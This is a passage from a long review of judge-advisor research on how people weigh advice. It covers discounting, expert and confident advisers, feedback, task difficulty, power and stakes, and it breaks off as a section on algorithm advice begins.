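Trouche and colleagues argue that people favor their own opinion because other people's interests rarely match theirs. Under this hypothesis, which they call vigilant conservatism, people evolved to discount advice by default and do so less when they trust the adviser or hear a good argument. The hypothesis explains the purpose of discounting, so it is compatible with several accounts of the mental process behind it.

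Jaquiery's *Context of advice* extends the argument beyond deception. An adviser may want to help but put in less effort than the judge would, because the judge has to live with the result. Advice can also lose information in communication. If a colleague sounds confident about everything, a judge who doesn't know this will mistake a guess for a firm opinion. Judges' own opinions have none of these problems, so people may come to the laboratory expecting little from advice and not change their minds after a few exchanges with a stranger. In Jaquiery's computer simulations of evolving populations, discounting emerged under such conditions. The simulations show that the explanation could work, but not that human discounting arose this way.

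*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* tests whether people respond to the risk of deception. In one experiment, 17 people estimated the dates of historical events with help from two advisers, whose advice came from the same process. Participants read that one adviser would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Before each final answer, they rated how honest the advice seemed. The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.60 for advice they rated as honest and 0.18 for advice they rated as deceptive. Even when they rated the advice as honest, the average WOA was 0.67 for the adviser with the good reputation and 0.48 for the other.

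In a second experiment, each question came with a different adviser, who belonged either to a group described as helpful or to one in which some members might mislead. Among the 46 people analysed, advice rated as honest had an average WOA of 0.55 when it came from the helpful group and 0.44 when it came from the other group, but the evidence for this difference fell just short of the standard Jaquiery had set.

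In these small experiments, suspicion consistently lowered the weight people gave to identical advice. As Jaquiery acknowledges, this doesn't show that suspicion causes ordinary discounting, when nobody has mentioned deception. Assurances of honesty didn't remove discounting either. In the smaller experiment, participants' first answers were wrong by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8. If those errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight on the advice is about 0.85, well above 0.67. A supporter of the theory could reply that a sentence of reassurance can't undo a lifelong expectation, but that reply makes the theory hard to disprove.

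By this argument, giving one's own opinion extra weight may not be a mistake, because a decision maker who can't check whose interests a recommendation serves might reasonably accept less accurate forecasts in return for some protection against manipulation.

### When judges have no first opinion

If people's own opinions keep them from using advice well, people without an opinion should use it better. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this with questions about the calories in foods. In the first study, 34 people saw the name of each food, gave an estimate, saw five randomly chosen estimates from other people and then answered again. Another 33, whom the researchers called blindfolded, saw only a letter in place of the name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

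Advice reduced the average error of the judges who knew the food from 91 to 76 calories. The blindfolded judges, who did not know what they were estimating, had an average error of only 66. The judges who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5 percent of the time. Although they had six opinions available, including their own, they were only about as accurate as the average of two random opinions.

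But a simple average of the six estimates had an error of only 55 calories. Blindfolding closed about half of the gap between the informed judges and the average, so the preference for one's own opinion was only part of the problem. People also combine other people's opinions imperfectly, even when they have no stake in any of them.

The second study tested whether recording an estimate caused the larger errors. None of the 89 participants gave a first answer, and the two groups differed only in whether they saw the food's name. The errors were almost the same as before, 76 calories for people who knew the food and 66 for those who didn't, so knowing the question was enough to make people less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take this as evidence against anchoring because there was no explicit first number, although participants could have anchored on a number they had only thought of.

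In the third study, with 92 people, blindfolded judges first estimated a food's calories from five opinions and then learned its name. They changed their answers about 80 percent of the time, but their average error barely moved, from 64 to 66 calories. People who had known the food from the start had an average error of 78. Delaying their own opinion thus kept most of the benefit of the blindfold, even though the judges went on to use that opinion. They didn't notice this benefit, and their confidence rose from 44 to 60 percent when they learned the name, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

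These results apply to judges who know about as much as their advisers. An expert who doesn't see the question can't use knowledge that the advisers lack. The procedure also works only when the advisers' errors are fairly independent, because a judge who doesn't see the question can't notice that all the advisers are wrong in the same direction.

Outside the laboratory, people more often see advice before forming a view than after. Five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) compared people who saw advice first with people who made an estimate, saw the advice and then revised. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it, even though they had no first answer to protect.

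People don't always defer more when they never write down a first guess. Someone who sees a number and knows something about the question can ask whether the number is too high or too low and move away from it. A blindfolded judge lacks that knowledge and has to rely on the advisers. Whether seeing a recommendation first makes a principal more or less deferential may therefore depend on how much the principal knows about the matter independently of the organization making the recommendation.

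## Do confident and expert advisers get more weight?

Judges who can't check an answer have to assess the adviser instead. They give more weight to advisers whom someone has described as good, and much more to advisers who sound sure. But descriptions can be wrong, and any adviser can sound sure. Judges are fairly good at recognizing unjustified confidence when they learn for free how accurate the adviser was, but poor at it otherwise.

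### What judges hear about the adviser

Bailey and colleagues sorted the results in their meta-analysis by what the experimenters had told judges about the adviser. Some descriptions suggested high quality, for example by calling the adviser an expert or the advice an average of many people's estimates. Neutral descriptions presented the adviser as just another participant, and low-quality ones as a novice. The average WOA was 0.48 for the high-quality descriptions, 0.37 for the neutral ones and 0.32 for the low-quality ones. (A separate pooling of the neutral advisers gave the figure of 0.38 quoted earlier.)

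These differences are small. By the formula for the best weight, the 0.48 given to supposed experts is right if the adviser's error variance is 1.08 times the judge's, and the 0.32 given to novices is right if it is 2.13 times. The average judge therefore acts as if supposed experts were slightly worse at the task than the judge, and a novice's typical error were only 40 percent larger than an expert's.

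The estimated gap in weight between expert and ordinary advisers may be too large. When Bailey and colleagues corrected for studies that might be missing, the gap halved, with the average weight falling from 0.48 to 0.41 for advisers described as high-quality and to 0.36 for those described neutrally. However, Egger's test found no significant asymmetry in either group on its own.

Bailey and colleagues write that judges gave supposed novices about the same weight as neutral advisers. They suggest that judges care more about the risk of bad advice from an average adviser than the chance of good advice, so they treat average advisers like poor ones. But in a regression that adjusted for the type of question and whether judges earned money for accuracy, the weights given to advisers described as low-quality and neutral did differ (p = 0.037). That adjustment may explain the discrepancy. Only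 24 samples included low-quality advisers, so the question is still open. If the weights really are about the same, anchoring could also be the reason.

Bailey and colleagues conclude that judges' weights depended on how good the adviser seemed and that the advice's actual accuracy added nothing. The evidence for the claim about accuracy is thin. They could code accuracy for only 35 percent of the results, so they left it out of the regression with several predictors. When they tested accuracy alone, it did predict WOA. The meta-analysis shows that descriptions of the adviser matter, but it can't show whether judges also notice good advice when nobody has described the adviser.

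### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Most advisers also reveal how sure they are. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) studied advisers who stated their confidence and earned a reward when the judge answered correctly, and also measured trust. According to *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025), judges who trusted their advisers more were more likely to take the advice and more confident after using it.

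In 2005, Van Swol and Sniezek compared five factors that might lead a judge to give the same answer as an expert adviser: the judge's trust, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the adviser's pay. The judge's trust and the adviser's confidence both correlated with matching the adviser. In a stepwise regression on all five, which keeps only factors that add predictive power to those already included, only confidence remained.

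Trust may still have mattered. If judges trusted confident advisers more, the measures of trust and confidence overlapped, and a stepwise regression can drop one of them even if both matter. The researchers also didn't control how confident the advisers were. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in such studies the confident advisers were often the accurate ones, so judges who followed them may have been using good information.

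To separate confidence from accuracy, Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had also been right more often. Price et al. use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and gets more answers right.

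Sah and colleagues explain that both advisers always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to the probability. If the other adviser said a stock had a 65 percent chance of rising, the overconfident one said 80 percent. Both were right about the direction for 18 of the 24 stocks.

Suppose stocks of this kind do rise 65 percent of the time. The overconfident adviser's forecast of 80 percent is then closer to the outcome in 65 percent of cases, so someone who checks the stocks one by one will usually find that adviser more accurate. But that adviser misses by more when the stock falls. The average squared error is 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65², or about 0.23, for the calibrated adviser and 0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.8², or 0.25, for the overconfident one. An adviser who always answered 50 percent, which tells the judge nothing, would also score 0.25.

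### When it makes sense to follow confidence

The confidence heuristic is reasonable if advisers are surer when they are more likely to be right. Suppose that an adviser's error variance is a third of the judge's on half of the questions and three times the judge's on the other half. The best weights on the advice are then 0.75 and 0.25. A judge who can't tell the two kinds of question apart does best by giving all the advice a weight of 0.375, which reduces the mean squared error from 1 without advice to 0.625. If the adviser honestly indicates which answers are more certain, the judge can use both weights and reduce the error to 0.5.

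If the adviser sounds certain every time and the judge gives all the advice a weight of 0.75, the judge's error is 0.25 on the half of the questions where the advice is good and 1.75 on the half where it is bad. The average error is 1, so the judge gains nothing from the advice.

Confidence is therefore useful mainly when it varies. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that when an adviser made several predictions, people took variation in the adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser with lower average confidence could even seem more expert if that confidence varied more.

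Researchers found that the confidence heuristic doesn't apply to everyone. They measured how reflectively people think with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence. The difference disappeared when the situation suggested that high certainty was justified.

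Price et al.'s third experiment seems to contradict this. People with a greater need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. The conflict may arise because enjoying thought is a different trait from resisting a tempting wrong answer. People who examined each stock carefully would also have noticed that the overconfident adviser was usually closer to the outcome.

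### What feedback does to an overconfident adviser

Sah and colleagues tested whether advisers can gain influence by claiming more confidence than they should. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges. They then saw which range an adviser thought most likely and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their answers. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture.

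Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who were either confident or unsure and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers claimed to be 95 percent sure on average, and unsure ones 30 percent. On the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right, and inaccurate ones were always two to four weight ranges off. Participants learned the person's real weight after each of these photographs. On the last five, all the advisers were right, but participants saw neither the adviser's confidence nor the correct answer.

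At the end, participants rated the adviser's competence, reliability, likability and other qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score. Accurate advisers scored higher if they had been confident (4.00) than if they had been unsure (3.67), but inaccurate advisers scored lower if they had been confident (2.23) than if they had been unsure (2.84). This supports what Sah and colleagues call the calibration hypothesis: once people can compare an adviser's confidence with the results, they judge advisers more harshly for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

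The average WOA was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Inaccurate advisers kept surprisingly high influence after being wrong five times in a row. Some of this apparent influence may come from the formula, because Sah and colleagues used the version that ignores whether participants moved toward or away from the advice.

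The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants found out how accurate the adviser was. One group learned this for free after each photograph, and another never did. A third group could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the average WOA, measured as before.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
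|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With free feedback, participants followed accurate advisers, and confident advisers had a small advantage that could have been due to chance. Without feedback, participants could not tell whether a confident adviser was right, and they adopted the adviser's answer almost entirely either way. An adviser who was wrong but 95 percent sure could move their estimates 20 to 40 pounds away from the true weight.

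Participants were more cautious in rating these advisers than in using their advice. They gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility score of 4.41 when they had seen the adviser's record and 3.54 when they hadn't. Yet the WOA was about the same, at 0.84 with the record and 0.89 without it. Trust ratings could therefore miss most of people's deference to advisers.

When participants had to pay for feedback, 56 percent never bought it. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 percent bought it at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one. Participants may have reasoned that a confident adviser was probably right and that they would learn little from feedback. But confident advisers are arguably the ones most worth checking, because people follow them further and their mistakes therefore do more damage.

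Among participants who never bought feedback, the average WOA was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unsure ones. Among those who bought it, confidence made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.68). Buyers gave much more weight to accurate advisers than to inaccurate ones (0.91 and 0.50). Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers may already have been more careful, and feedback may not explain the whole difference between buyers and non-buyers.

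The results seem to conflict with those of Price et al., whose students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they could see what had happened to each stock. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations. Price's students didn't have to make their own forecasts and don't seem to have earned money for accuracy, so they had less reason to pay attention. The two advisers in Price's study were also much closer in confidence, 15 points apart rather than 65.

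This suggests that feedback has limits. Judges can easily catch an adviser who is 95 percent sure and wrong five times in a row. It is much harder to catch one who claims 80 percent confidence and is right 65 percent of the time, because an adviser who really is right 80 percent of the time could do as badly over a few forecasts. A 65 percent record takes roughly 30 forecasts to look clearly worse than an 80 percent one. A later section covers how judges learn about an adviser over many rounds.

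Many advisers never build a record that anyone could check. Sah and colleagues give the example of political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, come with many conditions and take a long time to come true. On matters of opinion, there may be no result to check. In these cases the no-feedback row of the table, which shows the strongest effect of confidence, is probably the better guide. A principal who hears how past forecasts turned out only from the organization that made them is in a similar position, unless the principal pays for an independent check.

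### Advisers who overstate their confidence

The confidence heuristic would carry little risk for judges if advisers stated their confidence honestly. Sniezek and Van Swol's advisers had a reason to do so, because they earned more when the judge was right, and the judge knew this. But professional advisers often earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

Advisers overstate their confidence. Four experiments and a survey of professional advisers in Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021) support the explanation that they do this to promote themselves, even when other people punish it. The usual explanation is that overstating confidence works, since people prefer confident advice and seldom punish overconfidence. If Van Zant's explanation is right, feedback may protect the judge without making the adviser more honest.

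Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, found that people also adjust their stated confidence when competing. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain from scaring rivals away. Both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from encouraging rivals to compete. The researchers suggest that people who learn to overstate their confidence where it helps may keep doing so in similar situations where it doesn't. This could explain why Van Zant's advisers kept promoting themselves even when it hurt them, though the competition experiment involved no advice.

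### Advisers who show trust

Trust usually means the judge's trust in the adviser, but Haran and Weisel asked whether the adviser's trust in the judge also matters. That trust is not evidence of what the adviser knows, so a judge who cares only about accuracy should ignore it.

The experiments began with a version of the trust game. The first player had ten points and could pass either all ten or only one to a partner. The points tripled on the way, and the partner then decided how many to return. Passing all ten was a sign of trust, because the partner could keep everything. The first player then became the adviser, and the partner became the judge.

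In one experiment, 184 judges saw a grid of 400 colored cells for one second and said which of two colors was more common. Their advisers had seen it for eight seconds. When the advice contradicted a judge's first choice, the judge switched 62.5 percent of the time if the adviser had passed ten points and 37.6 percent if the adviser had passed one.

Another experiment tested whether trust leads people to follow bad advice. Judges estimated the average of 100 hidden numbers after seeing ten of them, and their adviser had seen either 20 or five. Haran and Weisel calculated that the best weight on the advice was 0.72 if the adviser had seen 20 numbers and 0.31 if the adviser had seen five. In both cases, judges gave more weight to advisers who had shown trust than to those who had shown distrust. This brought judges with well-informed advisers closer to the best weight, though still below it,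 and put judges with poorly informed advisers well above it. Judges whose poorly informed adviser had shown distrust were close to the best weight.

The trusting advisers had also given judges 30 points instead of three, so judges may have given their advice more weight because the gift put them in a better mood. A third experiment, with 609 people, tested this. Some judges received the points from one person and advice from another who hadn't played the game. The size of the gift then didn't significantly affect how much weight they gave the advice. Other judges received no points and watched their future adviser trust or distrust a stranger. They gave more weight to advice from a trusting adviser. Judges seem to infer something about the adviser from the trust they see.

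Judges also thought trusting advisers were better at the task. Across three of the experiments, they believed trusting advisers had given accurate advice in about one more round out of eight than distrusting advisers, although the advice was identical. Perceived accuracy explained only part of the effect, because trusting advisers got more weight even after the researchers adjusted for it.

To look for other reasons, Haran and Weisel asked 202 employed people in Israel to imagine a senior colleague who either let them lead an important presentation or gave it to someone else, and who later recommended a course of action on an unrelated question of opinion. How willing participants were to follow the colleague depended partly on how competent they thought the colleague was and partly on a wish to return the favor. Participants were responding to an imagined situation and may act differently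 at work. But if people do repay trust by taking advice, an adviser can gain influence over questions that have no correct answer, so no record of accuracy could show that the influence was undeserved.

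## Does deference rise with difficulty and fall with power or high stakes?

Judges tend to give advice more weight on hard questions and less when they feel powerful. High stakes don't seem to reduce the weight they give it, though the evidence on this is thin. The best-known result on difficulty comes from two studies, and one of their two authors is now unsure about them.

### The classic claim

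In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore compared how people used advice on easy and difficult tasks. The average WOA in their two studies was 0.41 and 0.39 on easy tasks and 0.52 and 0.54 on difficult ones, according to figures that Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) quote in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. The pattern was the same whether the advice appeared automatically or people had to ask for it. Gino and Moore concluded that people overweight advice on difficult tasks and underweight it on easy ones.

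Relying more on advice when a question is hard is a mistake only if the adviser finds the question about as hard as the judge does. The best weight on advice depends only on the ratio of the judge's error variance to the adviser's. If a harder question raises both variances from 1 to 9, the best weight stays at 0.5, and the judge has no good reason to move further toward the advice than before. If it raises the judge's variance to 9 but the adviser's only to 3, the best weight rises to 0.75.

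The overweighting in these studies was also very small. When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, a weight of 0.39 on advice leaves the mean squared error about 5 percent above the minimum, and a weight of 0.54 leaves it less than 1 percent above. If 0.5 was the right benchmark, judges used advice better on the difficult tasks than on the easy ones.

### Who collected the data

Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from. For the 2007 paper, Moore answered that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results. In a note last updated in November 2024, he writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analyzed the data. He adds that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is unsure whether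 the paper's claims are true or replicable.

The entry contains Moore's answers but no finding that the data are wrong. Still, a result that its own co-author can't check needs support from other data, especially since later researchers have built on it. Bailey and colleagues cite it to explain why people rely more on advice when questions are uncertain. Their meta-analysis also includes at least two samples from other papers that Gino co-wrote, but a few samples among 129 can't have moved the average of 0.39 by much.

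### Counting people in photographs

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) is the best independent test, with three preregistered experiments on about 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in each of ten photographs, with crowds ranging from 15 to 5,000. After each guess, they saw advice and guessed again. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so both showed the same kind of scene. The experiments attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

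In the first experiment, with 530 people, the weight on advice was 0.150 higher for hard photographs in the simplest model and 0.081 higher in the model with the most control variables. One of those controls was the judge's confidence in the first guess, and judges were much less confident about hard photographs. If judges move further toward the advice partly because they feel unsure, controlling for confidence removes some of the effect of difficulty, and the total effect is probably closer to 0.150. Gino and Moore's differences of 0.11 and 0.15 are in the same range.

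So the weight on advice does seem to rise with difficulty. The first two experiments can't show that it rises too far, because the advice was always the true number and the best weight was therefore 1 for every photograph. Judges couldn't know this, but they could reasonably expect a large crowd to reduce their own accuracy more than that of an algorithm or the average of 5,000 guesses.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bogert and colleagues used a version of the WOA formula that ignores whether a revision moves toward or away from the advice, so any wild second guess about a large crowd counts as use of advice.

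In the third experiment, the advice was right for half of the photographs and twice the true number for the other half. Judges gave the correct advice 0.11 more weight than the doubled advice. The model also has a large interaction between difficulty and the quality of the advice (−0.146). If the variables are coded as Bogert and colleagues describe, judges could tell good advice from bad only on the easy photographs and gave both about the same weight on the hard ones. This makes sense, since anyone can see that 30 is too many for a picture of 15 people, while 4,000 looks as plausible as 2,000 for a packed square. On hard questions, then, judges would both rely more on advice and be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

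The label also mattered, especially on hard photographs. In the first experiment, judges gave advice 0.108 more weight on easy photographs if they thought it came from an algorithm, and a further 0.036 on hard ones. In the second, where each judge saw both labels, the algorithm's advantage on easy photographs was too small to distinguish from chance (0.027), but it grew by 0.038 on hard ones. The increase in the third experiment was 0.037. These increases are small but consistent across the three experiments. They conflict with other work. Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty on people's preference for algorithms, and that other researchers had found people relying on algorithms less as tasks got harder.

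Wang and Du (2018) provide a smaller piece of evidence for the main effect of difficulty. They made a perception task harder by blurring the images and found that people took more advice.

### Hard questions, uncertain questions and matters of taste

Some questions are hard even though they have a definite answer, such as how many people are in a crowd. Others are hard to answer well because the answer depends on chance or because there is no correct answer. Researchers often group these kinds of difficulty together, although they affect the value of advice differently.

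Suppose a judge is forecasting next year's sales, which depend partly on things knowable now and partly on luck. Let J and A be the variances of the judge's and the adviser's errors about the knowable part, and N the variance due to luck. Luck adds N to the average squared error whatever weight the judge gives the advice, so the best weight doesn't depend on N.

Luck gives the judge no reason to rely more on the adviser, because the adviser can't foresee it either, but it makes good advice look less useful. With J = A = 1 and no luck, averaging the two estimates halves the error, from 1 to 0.5. With N = 4, averaging reduces the error from 5 to 4.5, or by 10 percent.

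On a matter of taste, such as how enjoyable a film is, advice can't make the answer more accurate. A judge may still have reason to move toward the advice, for example to fit in or because other people's agreement is the closest thing to a standard.

In their meta-analysis, Bailey and colleagues compared objective questions, which have one correct answer, with questions they called subjective or uncertain. When judges knew nothing about the adviser's quality, the average WOA was 0.35 for objective questions and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, one of the largest differences in the meta-analysis. But the second category includes both stock forecasts, which turn out right or wrong, and ratings of service providers, which don't. Most of the studies also asked only one type of question, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

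Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) made the comparison within one group of people, in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*. Three of the four researchers had worked on the meta-analysis, and they expected to confirm it. They showed 177 people in Australia the same 24 faces twice, once to estimate each person's age and once to rate from 0 to 100 how trustworthy the face looked. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group, and the researchers did not tell participants where it came from.

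Contrary to the prediction, the average WOA was higher for age (0.54) than for trustworthiness (0.39). Similarly, people in a 2011 experiment by Van Swol took more advice on mathematics problems than on how much they would like a film. If people take less advice on matters of taste, the high figure in the meta-analysis may come mainly from forecasts and other uncertain questions. This is a guess, because the two comparisons cover only a few kinds of question.

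Difficulty doesn't explain the result for faces, since participants said that judging trustworthiness was harder than judging age. Yet they were more confident in their judgments of trustworthiness. People can reasonably trust their answer to a hard question when nobody can prove it wrong. Participants also agreed closely about age and hardly at all about trustworthiness, so the average trustworthiness rating may have seemed like just another opinion.

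People whose first guesses were further from the advice gave it more weight when judging age (a correlation of 0.37) and slightly less when judging trustworthiness (−0.16). Phillips and colleagues call this distance "actual difficulty", but it measures disagreement with the average opinion, and disagreeing about trustworthiness isn't an error. They suggest that people judging age used the advice to correct themselves, while people judging trustworthiness looked for support for what they already thought.

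Even so, people who took more advice on one question tended to take more on the other (a correlation of 0.60). Deference therefore seems to depend partly on the person, not only on the question.

When people get advice at work, the way a question is presented may matter as much as its content. For example, they may follow advice on closing a factory much more closely if the adviser presents the decision as a difficult forecasting problem rather than a matter of priorities.

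### Judges who feel powerful

Most laboratory judges have no authority over anyone, unlike the people who receive most advice in organizations. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of power. In the first, a survey, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how much advice they took. In the second, people did an advice-taking task and reported how powerful and confident they felt. In the last two, the researchers manipulated people's sense of power before the task.

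All four studies found that people with more power took less advice, which the researchers attribute to greater confidence in their own judgment. In one experiment from *Powerful and unpersuaded*, an earlier conference paper (See, Rothman and Soll, 2010), a prompt that made people feel powerful raised their confidence in their first answers. The more confident people then took less of the advice.

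The methods make up for some of one another's weaknesses. The survey covers people with real power at work, but it can't show that power makes them less open to advice, because confident people who rarely listen may get promoted more often, and coworkers may rate bosses more harshly. The experiments do show cause and effect, but they only make participants feel powerful for a short time.

In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, which reports four experiments, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) asked whether powerful people at least listen to experts. In the first experiment, 107 students estimated people's weights from three photographs and earned a dollar for each answer within 10 lb of the truth. Each then wrote a few sentences, for what they believed was a separate study of writing skills, about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their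 last visit to a supermarket. Afterwards they estimated weights again with advice. Students who felt more powerful used the advice less.

In the next two experiments, people with little power or a neutral sense of it gave experts and experienced advisers more weight than novices. People who felt powerful discounted all advisers alike. Tost and colleagues explain that an expert's advice challenges a powerful person's standing, so the person competes with the expert and becomes more confident. On this account, the effect should disappear when the two cooperate. In the fourth experiment, the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative, and these participants gave experts more weight than novices.

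Gino co-wrote this paper with two others, and it is unclear who collected the data. Nothing shows that the data are wrong, but it is safer to rely on them only where other researchers have found the same thing. See and colleagues, working without Gino, found support for the claims that power reduces advice-taking and that confidence is part of the reason. They didn't test whether powerful people ignore the difference between experts and novices, so that claim is less secure.

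### A game show with a month's salary at stake

Bailey and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy made no difference to WOA once they adjusted for the type of question and the adviser's apparent quality, but judges in the laboratory usually play for only a few dollars. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied much larger rewards on the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), where a contestant answers questions such as how many meters a cow walks in 24 hours. The contestant wins a round by guessing closer to the truth than the average of more than 200,000 viewers, who play through an app. Only the final round decides whether the contestant takes home the money, which averaged about a month's salary by then.

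Three times in the game, the contestant can give a first answer, ask for advice, and then give a final answer, which closely follows the procedure of a judge-advisor experiment. The contestant can consult each of three sources once: friends or family, celebrities in the studio, and the average guess from the contestant's hometown. The data cover 49 contestants and 147 judgments with advice.

The average WOA was 0.58, well above the 0.39 in the meta-analysis and significantly above 0.5. The table compares the contestants' responses with the range that Løhre and Halkjelsvik give for laboratory studies.

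| Response to the advice | Game show | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Declined it | 12% | 25–60% |
| Gave it about equal weight | 22% | 17–25% |
| Adopted it whole | 22% | 2–13% |

The evidence that higher stakes increase deference is mixed. Contestants saved their advice for the later, more valuable rounds, and about 85 percent of them asked for it in each of the last two. The questions weren't getting harder, so contestants apparently wanted help when more money was at risk. In the final round, however, the amount at stake was uncorrelated with how much weight they gave the advice (a correlation of 0.001). With only 39 observations, a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

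The show also differed from the laboratory in ways that could raise the weight on advice. Contestants had asked for the advice, the advisers in the studio usually explained their reasoning, and an average of 663,000 people were watching in one season. Rejecting a parent's advice on television is awkward, and adopting a celebrity's answer spreads the blame if it is wrong. Choosing to ask doesn't seem to matter much, since the average WOA was 0.54 in the first five rounds, when contestants could wait, and 0.59 in the last one, when most had to use their remaining advice or lose it.

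Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the chance that imaginary patients had cancer and then saw an algorithm's estimate, which they gave an average weight of 0.54. Although the patients weren't real, doctors take such decisions seriously in their work. Together with Harvey and Fischer's finding that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on their most important judgments, this suggests that people take more advice when they think a decision matters. No study has randomly assigned some judges to risk a month's salary, so the effect of the stakes themselves is still unknown.

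Listening more didn't help the contestants. Their average error was 22 percent of the answer scale, and it would also have been 22 percent if they had ignored the advice or adopted all of it. Averaging the advice with their own estimates would have given 21 percent. The advisers were about as accurate as the contestants, but the two were on opposite sides of the truth only 30 times in 147, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

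Luck would produce this pattern. If N is 4 and J and A are both 1, as in the earlier example, and errors are normally distributed, the judge and the adviser are on opposite sides of the truth about 20 percent of the time, the same share as on the show. Averaging then lowers the typical error by about 5 percent, from 22 to 21 points. Shared misconceptions would produce the same pattern, but nobody can know how many balloons a remote-controlled car will pop. How much people defer makes little difference to accuracy on such questions.

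### What the powerful and confident lose

Ignoring advice does more harm when the adviser knows something the judge doesn't. In the fourth of See and colleagues' studies, participants with more power gave less accurate final answers, and NYU Stern, See's business school, reports that they would have done better by taking more of the advice. See and colleagues conclude that the most powerful decision makers can also be the least accurate.

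Giving a real expert's advice too little weight could greatly reduce accuracy. If the expert's error variance is a third of the judge's, the usual weight of 0.48 on expert advice leaves the mean squared error 39 percent above the minimum. If powerful people treat experts like novices, as Tost and colleagues found, they would give the expert a weight of about 0.32. Their mean squared error would then be twice the minimum, though still half of what it would be without advice.

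Confidence based on ability would justify some of this resistance, since a judge who is better than the adviser should move less toward the advice. But writing a few sentences about having had power over someone can't improve a person's estimates, so the confidence in those experiments was unjustified. Real executives usually have relevant experience, and some of their reluctance to take advice is probably right.

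Past success can also give people unearned confidence. On the game show, when the share of earlier rounds that a contestant had won without help was 50 percentage points higher, the contestant's weight on advice was about 0.5 lower. The estimate is shaky (p = 0.044), and an analysis that also compared different contestants found no effect. But the rounds involved so much luck that a few wins were weak evidence of skill, and the same may be true of a manager's two good years.

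People who ignore advice may also do worse on later questions. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested whether advice improves judges' own first estimates afterwards. In the first of three experiments, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They answered ten questions alone, then twenty more with advice from the same earlier participant throughout, advice from a different earlier participant each time, or no advice. The advisers' answers were off by 43 percent on average, against 64 percent for the judges, mainly because no adviser was wildly wrong.

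Across the experiments, judges made better first estimates on new questions after receiving advice, particularly good advice, even when nobody had told them how accurate the adviser was. A judge who repeatedly sees numbers lower than their own can work out that they tend to guess too high. They might still learn this if they reject the advice, but not if they are too confident to ask for it.

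## Do people weigh an algorithm's advice more or less than a person's?

People usually give advice somewhat more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, as long as they haven't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm appreciation. After seeing the algorithm err, many people prefer to rely on a human, even one who makes bigger errors, which is called algorithm aversion. The two findings come from experiments that asked people different questions, though for some years they seemed to conflict.

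### Watching an algorithm err

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared forecasts from simple formulas with human judgment and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of human health and behavior put the formulas' advantage at about 10 percent. Many experts refused to believe such results, and for decades anecdotes about their reactions were most of the evidence that people distrust algorithms.

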